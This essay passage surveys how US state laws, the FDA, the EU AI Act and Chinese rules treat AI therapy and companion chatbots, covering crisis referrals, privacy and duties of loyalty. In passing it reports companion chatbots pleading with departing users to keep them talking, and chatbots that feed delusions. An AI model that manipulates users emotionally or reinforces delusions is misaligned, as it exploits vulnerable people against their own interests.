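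Companies can also make the end of a conversation less abrupt by modeling it on therapy's fixed-length sessions. A chatbot could warn users ten minutes before the time limit, tell them when they can return, and use the remaining time to help them write to a friend.

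## What laws and medical regulators require

A company can adopt most of these limits voluntarily and drop them in its next update. Laws require some of them, but each law covers only certain products. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that nothing will get better and she cannot see the point of going on. The law might require the company to refer her to a crisis service or remind her that she is talking to software, or it might require nothing. Much depends on where she lives and how the company describes its product.

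### Therapy laws in Illinois, Nevada and Utah

Illinois has one of the strictest laws. Its *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, forbids anyone to provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. A state department can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation. The Act gives users no right to sue.

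The Act defines therapy as services provided to "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioural health. Under a broad reading, this covers ChatGPT whenever it helps someone calm down. But the Act exempts self-help materials that are available to the public and do not purport to offer therapy, and OpenAI could argue that this includes ChatGPT. The department or a court would have to decide.

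The Act is much clearer about licensed therapists. They may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but they need the client's written consent to record or transcribe a session with it. They may not let AI make treatment decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients or detect emotions. An Illinois psychologist apparently could not offer her patients a supervised chatbot between appointments, although they can use ChatGPT on their own. The ban on detecting emotions may also stop her from using software to spot when a patient's messages are becoming suicidal.

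Nevada's AB 406, also passed in 2025, focuses more on what a company claims and builds. It bars companies from claiming that their AI can provide mental health care, and from offering a system specifically programmed to do work that would require a mental health licence if a person did it. Fines can reach $15,000 per violation. The law clearly covers a chatbot sold as an AI therapist, but it probably doesn't cover one sold as an email-writing tool, even if people also use it for comfort.

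Utah allows AI therapy but regulates it. Its HB 452 (2025) covers generative chatbots if the company presents them as able to provide therapy or help with a mental health condition, or if a reasonable person would believe they can. The company must disclose that the chatbot is not human. With some exceptions, it may not sell what users write or use it to target advertisements at them. Fines are up to $2,500 per violation. A company gains a legal defence if it files and follows a safety policy that, among other things, puts users' mental health ahead of engagement and profit.

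Of the three laws, only Utah's limits what a chatbot company may do with a conversation afterwards. A ban on offering therapy may keep a product off the market, but it doesn't regulate the conversation records kept by companies whose products remain.

### Companion laws in California and New York

California and New York regulate AI companionship rather than AI therapy. California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), has applied since January 2026 to AI systems that respond in a human-like way and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. A general-purpose chatbot that remembers its users seems to be covered, because people use it for much more than productivity. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims also thinks SB 243 may apply to chatbots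 that weren't designed purely for social use.

Operators must have a protocol for preventing content that encourages or discusses suicide or self-harm from reaching users. The protocol must include referring people who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and operators must publish its details. If a reasonable person would think the chatbot was human, the operator must say that it is not.

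SB 243 gives minors extra protection. The operator must tell them they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions. However, these duties apply only to users the operator "knows" are minors, and the law does not require operators to check ages.

People injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. The minimum payment makes it easier to bring a case when a loss, such as weeks of distress, is hard to price. But they must still show that the violation caused an injury, which is the difficult part of cases like *Raine*.

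From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. The state will publish the figures, but they will be hard to interpret because SB 243 does not let operators include the number of users. By July 2026, a bill to change the law's main safety provisions had passed one chamber and reached an appropriations committee in the other, according to LegiScan's *CA SB300*.

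New York's law took effect in November 2025. It covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and carrying on a personal dialogue. This definition fits Replika better than ChatGPT. Operators must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service. They must also tell users of every age that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

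### When software becomes a medical device

Whether a product is a medical device under federal law depends partly on what it is intended to do. The FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing for its advisers, quotes the legal definition, which includes products intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a disease. Congress excluded software intended to encourage a healthy lifestyle and unrelated to any disease.

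A small change in a company's claims can therefore change what the law requires. The table uses examples from the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), its current guidance on low-risk products, and an FDA presentation (2025).

| What the product is for | How the FDA treats it |
|---|---|
| Managing stress | General wellness product, if low-risk |
| Tracking sleep, work and exercise, which may help someone live well with anxiety | General wellness product, if low-risk |
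| Giving patients diagnosed with anxiety a "Skill of the Day" to maintain their coping skills | The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules |
| Treating an anxiety disorder | Outside the wellness policy |

Software in the first three rows can reach the public without FDA review. The agency warns that falling under its wellness policy does not establish that a product is safe or effective.

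The policy covers only low-risk products, but the dangers it describes are mostly physical, such as burns from lasers and infections from needles. A chatbot that strengthens delusions could also be dangerous, so the FDA might argue that some emotional support apps are not low-risk. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* notes that the guidance does not specifically address AI products and leaves questions about generative AI open.

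A general-purpose chatbot can escape device regulation because its maker does not sell it as a treatment. OpenAI knows that some ChatGPT users are suicidal and publishes estimates of how many, but that knowledge does not mean it intends ChatGPT for their treatment. Under a 2021 FDA rule, for example, a company's knowledge that doctors use its device for another purpose does not by itself make that purpose an intended one. The FDA can also consider advertising and design, so a company that promised relief from depression could not rely on a small-print disclaimer.

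Diana Zuckerman, president of a health research centre, told the FDA that the distinction between wellness tools and medical devices is flawed, because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. The woman at two in the morning may have started by asking for help with a cover letter, and the company's stated purpose for its product stayed the same when the purpose of her conversation changed.

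### The FDA's advisers consider an AI therapist

The FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about generative mental health devices on 6 November 2025. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the committee's chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start that the meeting would not focus on broadly available AI tools, which include the chatbots most people use.

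The FDA presented its Digital Health Advisory Committee with a hypothetical patient with major depression who had refused therapy but was willing to use a prescription chatbot at home. It then asked what would change if people could buy the chatbot without a prescription, if it could diagnose depression on its own, and if it could treat several conditions. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) reports that members were more comfortable with treating mild symptoms than moderate or severe depression. They discussed requiring trials to show that an autonomous chatbot does as well as one with human involvement.

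Members also wanted long, high-quality trials run by independent researchers, and thought that waiting lists, which the Therabot trial used, might not be an ideal comparison. Other suggestions included a one-tap button for reaching emergency help, labels that warn against overuse, and versions designed for each age group of children and adolescents.

Members of the public disagreed about how far regulation should go. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, whose app Ash offers emotional support, argued that well-designed wellness chatbots carry little risk and should not face overly prescriptive new rules. Sneha Dave of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, wanted the FDA to regulate AI companions as medical devices because people already use them for mental health support.

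Michael Abrams of Public Citizen wanted rigorous trials but warned that once the FDA had authorised an autonomous chatbot, its maker might use the authorisation to defend itself against claims by injured users. Review before release might therefore weaken lawsuits over later harm, unless legislators preserved people's right to sue.

### A discussion paper instead of rules

In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a paper that asks for public comment and proposes no requirements. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's analysis, the FDA would judge a function's risk by how far it directs or takes action and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. A chatbot that explains what depression is would probably rank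 low, while one that changes a patient's treatment plan by itself would rank much higher.

There are too many possible conversations to test them all. The FDA therefore suggests assessing a system's competence partly as medicine assesses doctors, which MedTech Dive describes as a combination of exams, supervision and public reporting. The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release if monitoring afterwards were closer. This would help new products reach patients sooner, but Abrams had told the committee that the FDA too often approves products first and evaluates problems later. Monitoring also protects the first patients least, because the agency learns from what happens to them.

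Covington notes that the FDA's discussion paper does not explain which generative AI functions count as devices, which is the main question for general-purpose chatbots. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reports that patients, providers and companies sent hundreds of comments. Formal rules could still be years away. The FDA published a similar discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and Covington points out that the key guidance followed only years later.

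### Treatment before authorisation

The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive after the August paper that none used generative AI. *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026), a tracker published by an app company, reports no generative mental health product among the 1,614 authorisations on the FDA's list in late September. The agency has cleared other kinds of psychiatric software. In July 2026 it cleared Motivista, an app without conversational AI that patients with schizophrenia use alongside ordinary care.

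Some patients may receive generative AI therapy through an FDA-supervised pilot called TEMPO. The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) explains that the agency does not intend to enforce certain rules against participating manufacturers, including the requirement for authorisation before sale. In return, they collect and report data on how patients fare. The FDA has not yet evaluated whether the devices work for the uses in the pilot.

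Four companies had joined the pilot by 21 August 2026, according to *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* in Becker's Behavioral Health. Two of them make products that treat depression and anxiety. Limbic's Unpacked uses an AI voice agent to deliver cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone, with a clinician overseeing it. SonderMind offers adults an app to use alongside therapy or medication. MedTech Dive reports that the app is not meant for people with suicidal thoughts, mania, psychosis or post-traumatic stress disorder.

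These patients have protections that ChatGPT's users lack. Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2* describes requirements for clinician supervision and enhanced consent, so patients should know that they are part of a pilot. But without a comparison group, the data may not show much about whether the products work, since people on Therabot's waiting list improved too. Medicare's payment model also rewards providers when patients improve, so Medicare may pay for improvement that would have happened without the product.

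### Manipulation rules in Europe and emotional rules in China

The EU's AI Act has banned some forms of manipulation since February 2025, whatever the product is called. One ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. A regulator must show that the technique appreciably impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision and led them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that this decision caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to.

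Another ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities arising from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The regulator must show that the system materially distorted someone's behaviour and that this caused, or was reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, but it need not prove deception. Neither ban requires the company to have intended the harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

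These thresholds are high. The companion chatbots that De Freitas and colleagues tested pleaded with people who said goodbye, which kept them talking for another minute or so. That is hardly significant harm. The same pleas might qualify if they kept a man awake every night until he lost his job, since the Act recognises that harm can accumulate. A serious psychiatric illness may count as a disability, but a healthy 40-year-old who is lonely because his wife has just left him may have none of the vulnerabilities the Act lists, even though a company could easily exploit him.

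China regulates emotional interaction more directly. Its internet regulator published draft rules in December 2025 for AI services that imitate human personality and engage users emotionally, and final measures took effect in July 2026. The draft went further than any of the American laws. It required providers to assess users' emotions and dependence, remind them to take a break after two hours and let them leave easily. It also required a human to take over the conversation and notify a guardian or emergency contact if a user explicitly mentioned suicide.

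Such a rule does more for a person in crisis than an automatic message with a telephone number. It also requires a company to continuously evaluate its users' emotional state, in a country where the government can demand extensive access to company data. Defenders of mental privacy would object to this monitoring even if the draft's limits on using conversations for training worked perfectly.

### The same message under each set of rules

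The table shows what each set of rules would mean for the woman who writes at two in the morning that she cannot see the point of going on.

| Rules | What brings a chatbot under them | What they would mean for her conversation | Who enforces them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Providing or offering therapy | The company may not offer her therapy, but need not refer her to a crisis service | State licensing department |
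| Nevada | Claiming to provide mental health care, or programming a system for it | Much the same as in Illinois | State health authorities |
| Utah | Appearing able to provide therapy | The company must disclose that it is AI and may not sell her messages | State consumer protection division |
| California | Being able to meet social needs and sustain a relationship | The company must refer her to a crisis service if she expresses suicidal thoughts | Injured users |
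| New York | Simulating a sustained human relationship | The company must try to detect suicidal thoughts, refer her and remind her that it is not human | Attorney general |
| US device law | An intended medical use | Conditions of authorisation would apply, but a general-purpose chatbot usually needs none | FDA |
| EU bans | Harmful manipulation or exploitation | Nothing, unless the system distorts her behaviour and significant harm is likely | National authorities |
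| China's draft | Imitating a person and engaging users emotionally | The provider must assess her emotions, and a human must take over if she explicitly mentions suicide | Internet regulator |

Her message does not mention suicide. A cautious operator in California or New York would refer her anyway, since an unnecessary referral does little harm. Another operator might wait for a more explicit message and argue that it had followed its protocol.

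California's and New York's crisis rules cover suicide and self-harm, but not delusions or mania. A man who wrote that a chatbot had revealed his special mission would therefore get even less protection. An operator could comply with both laws while its chatbot encouraged him to resign from his job.

### Enforcement without a chatbot law

Consumer protection law applies to all these products, so regulators can use it without deciding whether a conversation was therapy. The FTC can act against companies that deceive customers or engage in unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. This unfairness test is closer to the argument about exploitation than any therapy law is.

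In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Snap and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots, limit their effects on children and make money from engagement. The commission used its power to conduct studies, so the orders did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. The companies' answers could include internal evidence about profit and dependence that outside researchers lack.

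States have gone further. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. The claims are untested, but they could apply to a general-purpose chatbot that medical regulation doesn't cover. However, a company can reduce its exposure to deception claims by promising less, without making its product any safer.

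### Privacy that depends on who is listening

The main US health privacy law, HIPAA, covers healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors. HIPAA protects the psychiatrist's notes if the woman tells her psychiatrist that she cannot go on, but it usually does not apply if she tells ChatGPT. Illinois's therapy law has the same gap, because its confidentiality rule covers only licensed professionals' records and their communications with people seeking therapy.

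Some laws instead regulate how companies handle personal information. Washington State's My Health My Data Act (2023) protects health information outside medical settings, including conditions a company infers from other data, and lets consumers sue. European data protection law also gives health data special protection. In 2025 Italy's privacy regulator fined Replika's developer €5 million, partly because the company had failed to identify a proper legal basis for processing users' data and had no effective age checks.

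In 2025 Altman argued that conversations with AI should have a legal privilege like the one that covers conversations with a doctor or lawyer. American courts do not recognise such a privilege. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York, Jed Rakoff, ruled that attorney-client privilege did not cover a defendant's conversations with Claude about his case, partly because Claude is not a lawyer.

A privilege would help the teacher whose former husband wants her chat log for a custody dispute. But it would not stop the company from reading the log, training a model on it or selling it with the business. It could also let the company withhold evidence of its failures. If OpenAI had been able to claim the privilege for itself, the Tumbler Ridge families might never have seen the shooter's conversations. Legislators could avoid some of these problems by giving the privilege to the user and making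 an exception for lawsuits against the operator. They would still have to explain why a company should get the secrecy granted to therapists without taking on their duties.

The law professors Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed one such duty, a duty of loyalty, in 2021. It would bar a company that people trust with their data from using that data or designing its product in ways that conflict with their best interests. The company could charge the widower an ordinary subscription, but it could not make him feel guilty for saying goodbye or offer him an expensive upgrade when he is most distressed. Unlike a privilege, this duty would also apply outside court.

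Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised a closely related proposal in 2019, doubting that a company could be loyal to its users while its managers had to serve shareholders who profit from capturing users' attention. Someone would also have to decide what a user's best interests are. A company might cite loyalty to justify ending a conversation that a grieving woman badly wants to continue. A duty of loyalty seems most workable when it forbids specific conflicts of interest, as Utah does with targeted advertising, and leaves other choices to the user.

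### Little evidence of results

There is no good evidence yet that any of these laws has reduced suicides, psychiatric emergencies or emotional dependence. Most of the laws are less than two years old, and companies changed their products for other reasons during the same period. Character.AI, for example, banned open-ended chat for minors after several families had sued but before SB 243 took effect.

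Because of Illinois's law, Slingshot AI stopped offering Ash in the state. It told would-be users there that the law had banned apps like its own while leaving unregulated chatbots free to cause harm. The company had an obvious interest in saying this, but the risk is real. Someone in Chicago who lost access to Ash could take the same worries to a general-purpose chatbot with no stated mental health purpose.

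Researchers could find out how often this happened by asking people who tried to sign up for Ash in Illinois what they used instead. They could then compare these people's distress six months later with that of new users in neighbouring Indiana.
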